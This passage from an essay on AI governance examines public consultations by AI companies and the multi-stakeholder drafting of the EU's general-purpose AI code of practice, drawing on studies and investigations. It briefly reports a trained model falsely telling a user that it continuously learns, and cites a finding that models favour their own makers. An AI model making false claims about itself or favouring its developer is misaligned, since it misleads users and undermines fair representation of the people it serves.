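5. Someone decides what follows. A company can adopt the cheap proposals and postpone the expensive ones.

This can happen without bad faith, because a survey has to be short and a company that writes one will naturally ask about the issues its teams are already debating.

### The collective constitution experiment

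The best-documented consultation is one that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tries to connect public input to decisions about AI. It built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles. During training, the model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices shape its behaviour. Anthropic's staff had compiled Claude's list themselves, partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the experiment tested what would happen if the public supplied the list instead.

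*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of a public consultation. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who were roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, though it could not balance the sample by race. The researchers invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. The filter improved the data, but it also excluded people who never talk about AI but may be affected by it.

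In the instructions, participants were asked to help pick rules for a chatbot and told they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because changing a model's principles would not give it a way to report anything. They had started the process with 21 example statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. At least six of the 21 reappear almost word for word among the final principles, including one against threatening or aggressive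 answers, though Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference to the outcome. Few people want a threatening chatbot, so participants might well have proposed the same things unprompted.

### How the consensus score works

Counting all the votes together would let a large group outvote a small one on every issue. Polis therefore sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted, and in this experiment it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus. For a statement s, it is the estimated probability that a random member of each group agrees, multiplied across the groups:

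GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Suppose, with invented votes, that group A has ten members and group B has five.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should admit its mistakes | 9 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 93% | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 |
| The AI should put the common good above individual rights | 10 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 73% | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 |
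| The AI should be funny | 7 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 67% | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

The common good beats humour in a simple count, but humour gets the higher score because neither group strongly opposes it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small, united group can keep a statement's score low. It also suggests adding one to each group's count of "agree" votes and two to its total votes, so that a statement with no votes starts at one half. In groups this small, that would lower the top score to 10/12 × 6/7, or 0.71. With hundreds of voters, it makes little difference.

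Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups would have needed about 85% in each to reach it.

The result depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had treated all 15 people in the example as one group, the statement about the common good would have scored 0.73 and just passed. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticizes the process for lacking formal guarantees from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would also govern people who disagreed. Under this scoring, a united minority can block a statement, which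 weakens that objection but doesn't remove it.

A more serious problem is that consensus scoring leaves the contested choices with the company. In the real experiment, participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the collective good above individual rights or personal liberty above collective welfare, and neither position made it into the constitution. A chatbot still has to respond when a user raises such an issue, and the company that trains it will decide how. The statements that do pass are ones nearly everyone supports, which the company would probably have followed anyway.

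### How the two models compared

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts overlapped with Anthropic's. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities. It had no close match for Anthropic's principles about medical advice or suitability for children.

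Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

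The ratings come from people who compared the models' answers side by side. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the difference in harmlessness was small, and it was barely statistically significant. Bias fell most for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on it.

The two models also answered some questions differently. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model said it was real, while the other model declined to give a view. But the public model told a user that it continuously learned and improved, which was false. One of its principles favoured responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". Participants had also voted for truthfulness, but nobody had asked them which principle should take priority when two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they had no direct way to measure whether either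 model followed its constitution.

The experiment showed that using public input was technically feasible and barely reduced the model's performance, yet little of that input reached Anthropic's products. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents as the company's own vision for Claude's values and behaviour. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that the document does not specify who has to approve changes. Anthropic may have good reasons for not using more public input, because a document with long explanations is harder to assemble from one-line statements, but the 2023 participants had been told that they were helping to make decisions.

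### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grants paid ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with ways for groups of people to decide how AI models should behave. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that these experiments ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising issues. It concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

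The same year, OpenAI took part in a consultation on the broader question of what would make AI safe for the public. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked endings to a sentence on this question, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. OpenAI did not agree to act on the results, but it agreed to join a discussion of them, consider them and respond, which is more than most participants in corporate surveys are promised.

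OpenAI's largest published consultation concerned its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree and presented four possible responses to each. Each participant ranked the responses to between five and 20 prompts and explained their choices.

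OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same responses using the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, but this is limited evidence that they endorsed the Spec. If the figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may have influenced how the model applied the Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

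Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change the higher-level rules in its Model Spec, where its own platform-wide rules are. Summaries by two AI firms, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), list the main outcomes.

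| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic | Adopted | Clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Could enable political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and product work |

OpenAI gave up very little by adopting the change, which mostly made an existing rule clearer. Its refusal to allow tailored political content is harder to explain as self-interest, because many participants wanted the feature and OpenAI rejected it over the danger to people outside the conversation. A participant who ranks four answers to one prompt has little reason to think about millions of such messages before an election. If the survey had been binding, the result could have been worse for the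 public.

A large share of survey participants supported allowing erotica, which OpenAI already intended to do eventually. The company's well-being council later opposed the plan because of concerns about children's safety and emotional dependence, which OpenAI had admitted participants did not consider. OpenAI therefore had advice on both sides and no obligation to explain why it would follow one group over the other.

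### Meta's community forums

Meta used deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced information and access to experts, have them discuss the subject in small groups, and then survey them again. The second survey is meant to show what people think once they know more.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* covers an October 2023 forum on chatbots with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In its full report, the lab (2024) found some substantial and statistically significant changes of opinion. For instance, people who had never used chatbots were initially much less willing to let them be offensive, but the views of users and non-users generally moved closer together during the discussions. Participants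 in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10.

Meta also drew attention to a change in people's general view of AI. *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact before the forum, and over 50% did afterwards. In a group of that size, one or two people changing their minds could have turned the slight minority into a majority. People may like AI more when they are better informed, but a company that sells AI benefits from such a result whether or not it acts on the participants' recommendations. It therefore has a reason to publicise that figure first.

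A year later Meta and Stanford held another forum, with 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Meta's *Community Forums*. One of the two questions was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Participants could discuss how an agent should use the information it has about someone, but the question was worded as if agents should be proactive and personalized. A company with a lot of personal data would like to build such agents.

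Working with a university gives these forums a more credible method than a company could offer alone. Meta also publishes the results, which other firms, researchers and governments can then use, according to the company's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024). A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using such input was "very real", though it was still working out how best to do so. Yet Zuckerberg reportedly consulted almost nobody about the policy changes he announced in January 2025, only three months after the 2024 forum.

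### Consultation by AI agents

Google DeepMind tested a way of consulting people in which an AI agent interviews each participant and then argues on their behalf, in their absence, with other agents (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). The team first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people had to write rules for swarms of AI agents. The agents already agreed, so every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The team therefore switched to a task with more conflict, dividing a fixed budget among four AI safety priorities.

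The researchers measured each person's influence by how close the final budget was to the one that person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

Across 5,947 simulated discussions, agents got outcomes closer to what the person they represented wanted when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later and running on Claude Opus 5 also helped, while agents running on Mistral Large had less influence than the rest. People who know how to instruct an agent, or have access to a better one, could therefore have more influence than others.

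The team then had 746 people try three methods. They discussed a budget with four AI agents, sent an agent to discuss it for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they liked sending an agent better than relying on the single AI. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the other two methods, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Participants didn't deliberate with other people, so the experiment doesn't show how agents compare with a real public meeting.

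Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could deliberate about private information that companies and governments can't readily share. This could be useful, since a company can't show a thousand strangers how its model helped with a cyberattack. But Google's Gemini model represented the human participants and wrote the final budgets. *Corporate Loyalty* found that models can favour their own makers, so participants deliberating about whether Google should delay a product would need agents that Google had neither built nor instructed.

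### What companies have asked the public about

In 2026, Anthropic heard from far more people than any earlier consultation had. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many hoped for more time outside work. Their answers may be useful for designing products, but Claude users are not a representative sample of the public, and asking people what they hope for is different from asking them to judge a decision.

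| Consultation | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Which AI risks matter most |
| Anthropic's collective constitution, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Rules for a chatbot |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Principles for chatbots |
| Meta and Stanford, 2024 | 887 people in five countries | How AI agents should behave |
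| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which responses are best |
| Anthropic's user survey, 2026 | 81,000 Claude users | Hopes for AI |
| Google DeepMind's experiment, 2026 | 746 people | How to divide a safety budget |

Most of these consultations were about how a product should behave. DeepMind's budgets and the 2023 exercise on risks came closer to safety policy, but neither consulted participants on an actual company decision. There is no public sign that any of these companies has asked a representative group whether to release a model, how much risk to accept or who should control the company. Huang and colleagues explicitly excluded organisational and governance decisions from their experiment, and worried that it might distract from the need for public input on those decisions.

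Companies have a practical excuse for not consulting the public on release decisions, which are urgent and depend on confidential tests. The excuse is weaker for safety limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman signed in November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. How far machines should exceed humans is a question of values as well as engineering, and ordinary people could debate it without seeing any source code. The excuse is weaker still for corporate structure, which people can discuss without understanding how a model works.

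### Participation without power

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who studied city planning, ranked forms of public participation on a ladder by how much power they gave people. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI and places user surveys and one-off consultations on its tokenistic middle rungs, because they give people no enforceable right to influence decisions. The company consultations above mostly belong there. Anthropic's experiment ranks a little higher because participants' votes largely determined one model's training, but customers didn't use that model.

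Critics call the worst cases "participation washing". *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes the charge that participation benefits designers at the participants' expense and manufactures consent for decisions that others made undemocratically. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, collects similar warnings, including one about processes whose agenda is fixed before participants join. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that participatory AI governance has become very good at recording what communities say "without allowing it to constrain institutional power".

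OpenAI says a key goal of its survey is to make its decisions about model behaviour more legitimate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* goes further and says that public feedback such as collective alignment helps "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves. But the survey does not give humanity that control, because it covers 1,000 people who cannot require OpenAI to change anything.

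The criticism can go too far, though. Nobody has shown that a consultation let an AI company push through a decision it would otherwise have had to abandon. A company can also learn from people whose advice it isn't obliged to follow. The principles from participants in Anthropic's experiment emphasized disability more than the company's own list did, and they produced a less biased model. *Participatory AI* (2025) makes the criticism more carefully, arguing that where power is very unequal, participation may not be enough, and affected communities sometimes need ways to resist a system as well as comment on it.

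#### Commitments and outside agendas

A company that wants to answer its critics can promise in advance to publish a consultation's results and respond to each recommendation by a fixed date. OpenAI has done part of this. It promised a response in 2023, and in 2025 it released the survey data and explained why it had turned some proposals down, so outsiders can see where it departed from public opinion. But it never asked participants whether its proposals matched what they had meant.

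A promise to respond is of limited use if the company also writes the questions. Participants on Polis could add statements about how a chatbot should behave, but a statement about whether Anthropic should slow down would have been irrelevant. The main request from the mathematicians who advise OpenAI was that it stop testing advanced problems on private models, a subject the company would have been unlikely to raise if it had chosen the questions. A university or nonprofit could set the agenda for a public consultation instead, if its funding did not depend on pleasing the company.

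#### Citizens' assemblies

Unlike survey respondents, members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and deliberate over days or months before making recommendations. Organisers choose them by lottery so that they resemble the population. When a public body convenes the assembly, AI companies do not choose the question or the participants.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a public consultation on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence from governments would protect it from countries that want to win the AI race, but only governments could force a company to comply, so its recommendations would have to rely on publicity.

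Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes using government contracts to give citizens power over how AI models behave. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. It would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by companies, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures. A federal testing centre would assess how models behave under each candidate, but would not choose between them. Companies could ignore the council's choices, but they would lose access to federal contracts that required one of the three.

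Frazier's proposal deals with the fifth step, because a company that rejects the result faces a penalty. Companies could still influence earlier steps, however. AI companies would submit some of the constitutions, and industry experts would help write the training materials. These experts know the subject best, and members who don't already understand it would depend heavily on them. The council would also have no say over releases or corporate structure, and a government could drop the contract rule when it became inconvenient.

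Public bodies can run empty consultations too. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* is mainly about American public agencies, where one director said sharing power "feels a little foreign". Governments also consult while writing rules for AI companies, as the European Union did for its code of practice on general-purpose AI. They keep the final say, as companies do, but voters can remove a government.

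### When the company keeps the final say

Public consultation alone doesn't make a risky release less profitable. Unless a company has promised to publish the public's advice and would lose business by defying it, it can consult on questions that barely affect its profits, follow most of the advice, and still decide alone on the questions that affect profits most.

Evaluators should estimate the chance of an accident, but people have to say for themselves how large a chance they would accept and in return for what benefits. Suppose the company in the earlier invented example had consulted a citizens' assembly beforehand and published a limit of 0.2%. If an outside evaluator then put the risk at 1%, the company's directors, or a trust or safety committee with the power to stop the release, would have a public standard to enforce.

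## Rules written jointly by companies, civil society and governments

In a multi-stakeholder process, outsiders help write the rules, whereas a company that consults the public decides alone what to do with the answers. Some of these processes produce guidance that companies may ignore, while others produce codes that a regulator relies on when it enforces a law.

### How a joint process works

The organiser has to decide who gets a seat and how much each seat counts. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber, sorts its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with a third of the votes each. Timber companies therefore can't outvote everyone else by joining in large numbers.

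Whoever sets the agenda decides which questions the group discusses. A small team then has to write the text, because hundreds of people can't draft a document together, and that team chooses which comments to accept. Some groups approve the text by a vote, while others need consensus, which stops a majority from overriding a minority but also lets a company block any rule that would cost it money. Once the rules exist, the group may check whether members follow them, or it may let members check themselves.

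Equal seats don't give participants equal influence. Suppose, using invented figures, that four working groups each discuss part of a draft and participants have two weeks to comment. If a company assigns 20 people and a charity assigns one, each working 40 hours a week, the company can spend 400 hours on each part and the charity 20. The company's lawyers can also send in finished wording, and a drafter with a deadline may find it easier to adopt that than to turn a charity's general objection into text. Companies also know more, so if a developer says that a proposed test would delay every launch by six months, few others in the room can check.

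Companies gain further leverage if they can refuse to sign. Suppose ten developers each pose the same risk. A strict code would halve the risk from each company that signs, but only two would sign. A weaker code would cut the risk from each signer by only a fifth, but nine would sign. The strict code would remove 10% of the total risk and the weaker one 18%, so even drafters who care only about safety should choose the weaker one. Companies know this, so they have a reason to threaten to stay out. The threat is much less effective if the law imposes similar duties on companies that don't sign.

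### The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A code of practice fills in the detail. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes how its AI Office, which enforces these rules, organised the drafting:

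1. The AI Office invited applications in July 2024 and opened the process on September 30 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, charities, academics and copyright holders.
2. It appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. There were 13 chairs and vice-chairs in all.
3. The chairs published a draft, took comments in meetings or in writing within two weeks, and revised it. The second draft came out on December 19 and the third on March 11, 2025.
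4. Developers of general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate workshops, starting in October 2024.
5. After a last round of comments the chairs wrote the final version, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, about two months late.

Participants could comment on the text but did not vote on it. No company could veto a sentence, so the chairs had more freedom than they would have had in a group that needs consensus. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to approve the result, and the code would have achieved little if the main developers had refused to sign it. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that without the developers' signatures the code would be "a joke". The quotation appears in *Coded for Privileged Access*, the group's joint investigation with LobbyControl,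 which draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers.

### What changed between the drafts

The chairs weakened several duties as the drafting went on.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess (second draft) | A risk for "potential consideration" (third draft) |
| Training data from other parties | Carry out copyright due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information (third draft) |
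| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit such uses of the model | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk (third draft) |
| Outside assessment | Independent assessment of systemic risks, including model tests (third draft) | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions (final code) |
| Publication | Information relevant to the public's understanding of systemic risks, where necessary (third draft) | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where necessary (final code) |

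The change on discrimination is the best evidence that lobbying worked. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked for it in identical words before it appeared in the third draft. This doesn't prove that the chairs acted because of the request, since they also had a legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and far less capable software can also discriminate. The final code again lists risks to fundamental rights among the types that developers must consider when identifying systemic risks.

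The chairs also dropped performance indicators from the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Without them, outsiders have fewer fixed benchmarks for measuring a company, though such indicators can be crude.

An outside model evaluation is narrower than an assessment of systemic risk because it need not cover the company's own safeguards. The duty to use outside evaluators also has exceptions for a developer whose model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, and for one that can't secure qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). Good evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often, and a developer that offers poor terms or starts looking late is more likely to need it.

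Where the duty applies, it is stronger than most private contracts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include a model's internal signals, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the final safety chapter, also defines independence, which the White House accord does not. An independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition doesn't clearly rule out a fee from the developer, and an evaluator who meets it may still want to be invited back.

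The code's rule on publication gives developers more discretion. They must publish a summary of their safety framework and of each model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office receives much more than the public does, including detailed descriptions of evaluations if it asks for them.

### The complaint of privileged access

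The separate workshops caused the main dispute over the process. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend. They had expected minutes, but sources said these never arrived.

In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, but they could react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Participants sometimes had to request a speaking slot before they had received the document under discussion. Many civil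 society groups had one or two people following the whole process. They got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to a participant from the rights group Article 19, the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text near the end of drafting. If so, they could object to wording that nobody else outside the process had seen.

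Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the complaint, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account that it invited developers to dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings because the code was mainly addressed to them.

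That reason is a better defence than the denial, because developers know which tests are feasible and a code that demanded impossible ones would have helped nobody. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. They did outnumber them, but a thousand people who can vote on questions may have less influence than 15 companies that can discuss the wording with the people drafting it. The Commission could have kept the workshops and reduced the imbalance with little effort by publishing their minutes and giving everyone the same drafts at the same time.

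In a letter reproduced in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code's chairs promised to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. In a closing statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They are judging their own work, but the claim is plausible because few governments in 2025 had asked developers for anything as detailed.

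#### The consultants

The Commission also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to help with the drafting. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Microsoft, Google and Meta were paying corporate members of CEPS.

Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and sometimes summarised participants' written comments for the drafters. With a thousand participants, such summaries partly determine which objections the chairs notice, though nobody has shown that the consultants slanted one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be a problem politically. They fairly clearly do amount to one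 under the medical definition. In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

Civil society groups disagreed about whether to stay. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others feared that their presence would make a weak code look legitimate, but that the code would become even weaker without them. Members of Meta's Oversight Board faced a similar choice in 2025, but unlike the civil society groups, they could issue binding orders and would lose that power by leaving.

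### Signatures and enforcement

Meta's top lobbyist had said that the company would not sign the code without significant changes, and Meta did not sign even the weakened version. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Like Meta, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

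Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's obligations apply whether or not a company signs. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that a company can show compliance by following the code, which brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, have to prove compliance in some other way.

Those obligations became enforceable on August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office can now demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. Later that month, the office sent its first formal questions to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

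The European Commission sent questions about safety to about ten developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the questions covered independent external evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how to conduct such evaluations. A developer that relied on one of the exceptions may now have to explain why to the Commission, which can fine it.

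Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed the code or to comply with its chapters another way. If the regulator treats the code as the normal measure of compliance even for companies that didn't sign, every concession in the drafting matters more, and companies gain less by threatening to stay out of the next version.

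A code can also require less than the law it is based on. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained about energy use. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* explains that the Act requires developers to keep current information on the energy used to develop a model, while the code allegedly exempts them in some cases. The Ombudsman later asked the Commission for more clarity.

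The AI Office may not have enough people to check what it receives. The chairs had recommended 100 staff for its safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. In June 2026 the office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

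It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, another of the chairs' recommendations. Under the code, one sign of a healthy attitude to risk is that a company does not retaliate against staff who give regulators information about systemic risks. This wouldn't obviously protect an employee who spoke to a private evaluator such as METR, which was the issue when OpenAI dismissed its safety researchers.

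After publication, the signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. How the code is interpreted can matter as much as its wording. For instance, what counts as a "reasonable effort" to find an evaluator will depend on what the AI Office accepts. The groups that commented on the drafts should be able to comment on these interpretations too, but taskforce membership comes with signing the code.

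### Two membership bodies

The Partnership on AI and the Global Network Initiative have no regulator behind them. Companies join voluntarily and can leave.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and it soon brought in nonprofits and academics. It issues guidance on subjects such as AI-generated media and the release of powerful models. It can't penalise members that ignore this guidance, but it has persuaded some companies to publish accounts of how they applied its guidance on AI-generated media.

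In 2019 the partnership published a report criticizing software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and warned against using it to decide whom to detain. The report was useful, but selling such software was not a main business of the large technology companies that had founded the group. Facial recognition affected their interests more directly, since Amazon and Microsoft sold it.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had an increasingly small role in the partnership. It had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which it did not expect the partnership to support. A forum that includes the sellers of a product will struggle to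 recommend banning it. The partnership exists to find common ground, and members remain free to campaign elsewhere, but this lets companies get credit for taking part without having to concede anything.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) goes further by checking its members. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities data that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. Members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand personal data or the removal of content.

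Every few years, an outside assessor examines each company's policies and how it handled a sample of government demands. The company chooses and hires the assessor from a list approved by the GNI's board. The board, which includes companies as well as the other groups, reads the assessor's report and decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and improving over time.

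The approved list prevents a company from hiring an assessor who knows nothing about the subject, but assessors still compete for the company's business, as the auditors in Gujarat did before the experiment. Companies can also withhold privileged information and trade secrets. The public receives the board's verdict and a summary with selected examples, while the full reports stay confidential. In the first three rounds, the board found that every company it assessed was making good-faith efforts. The companies that join such a body may well be the conscientious ones, but because every assessed company passed, the results give outsiders little help in telling good members from mediocre ones.

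Two departures from the GNI show different weaknesses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which also had a member on Axon's board, left in 2013 after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. American law barred the companies from telling fellow members what they had been ordered to do, and the EFF was no longer willing to sign joint statements with them. The GNI could not have fixed this by changing its procedures. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left in 2016 over matters that the GNI's members could have changed. It considered the standards and assessments too weak and the organisation too dependent on company money.

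### The study of 40 initiatives

Other industries have used multi-stakeholder initiatives for longer than the AI industry has. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, examined 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies in fields such as clothing, mining and palm oil. It compared their published rules on governance, monitoring and complaints, and also drew on interviews, existing research and its staff's roughly ten years of experience with such initiatives.

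Only about five of the 40 initiatives (13%) had people from affected communities on their governing bodies. International charities usually spoke for the workers or villagers instead. A charity may do this well, but its staff don't face harms such as dust or the loss of land if it agrees to a bad compromise.

Monitoring was also weak, because many initiatives relied on companies' own reports or on short visits by auditors. Workers are unlikely to tell auditors about abuse when managers are nearby, and short visits can also miss safety hazards. In August 2012 the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, obtained a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard that companies, unions and charities had developed together. About three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked doors.

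MSI Integrity found that the initiatives were not designed to provide victims with an effective remedy. Some had no complaints procedure, and others could expel a company but not make it compensate anyone. It concluded that they can be valuable places to learn and build trust, but that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights or treat them as a substitute for regulation. It also argued that workers and communities should have a say in running companies.

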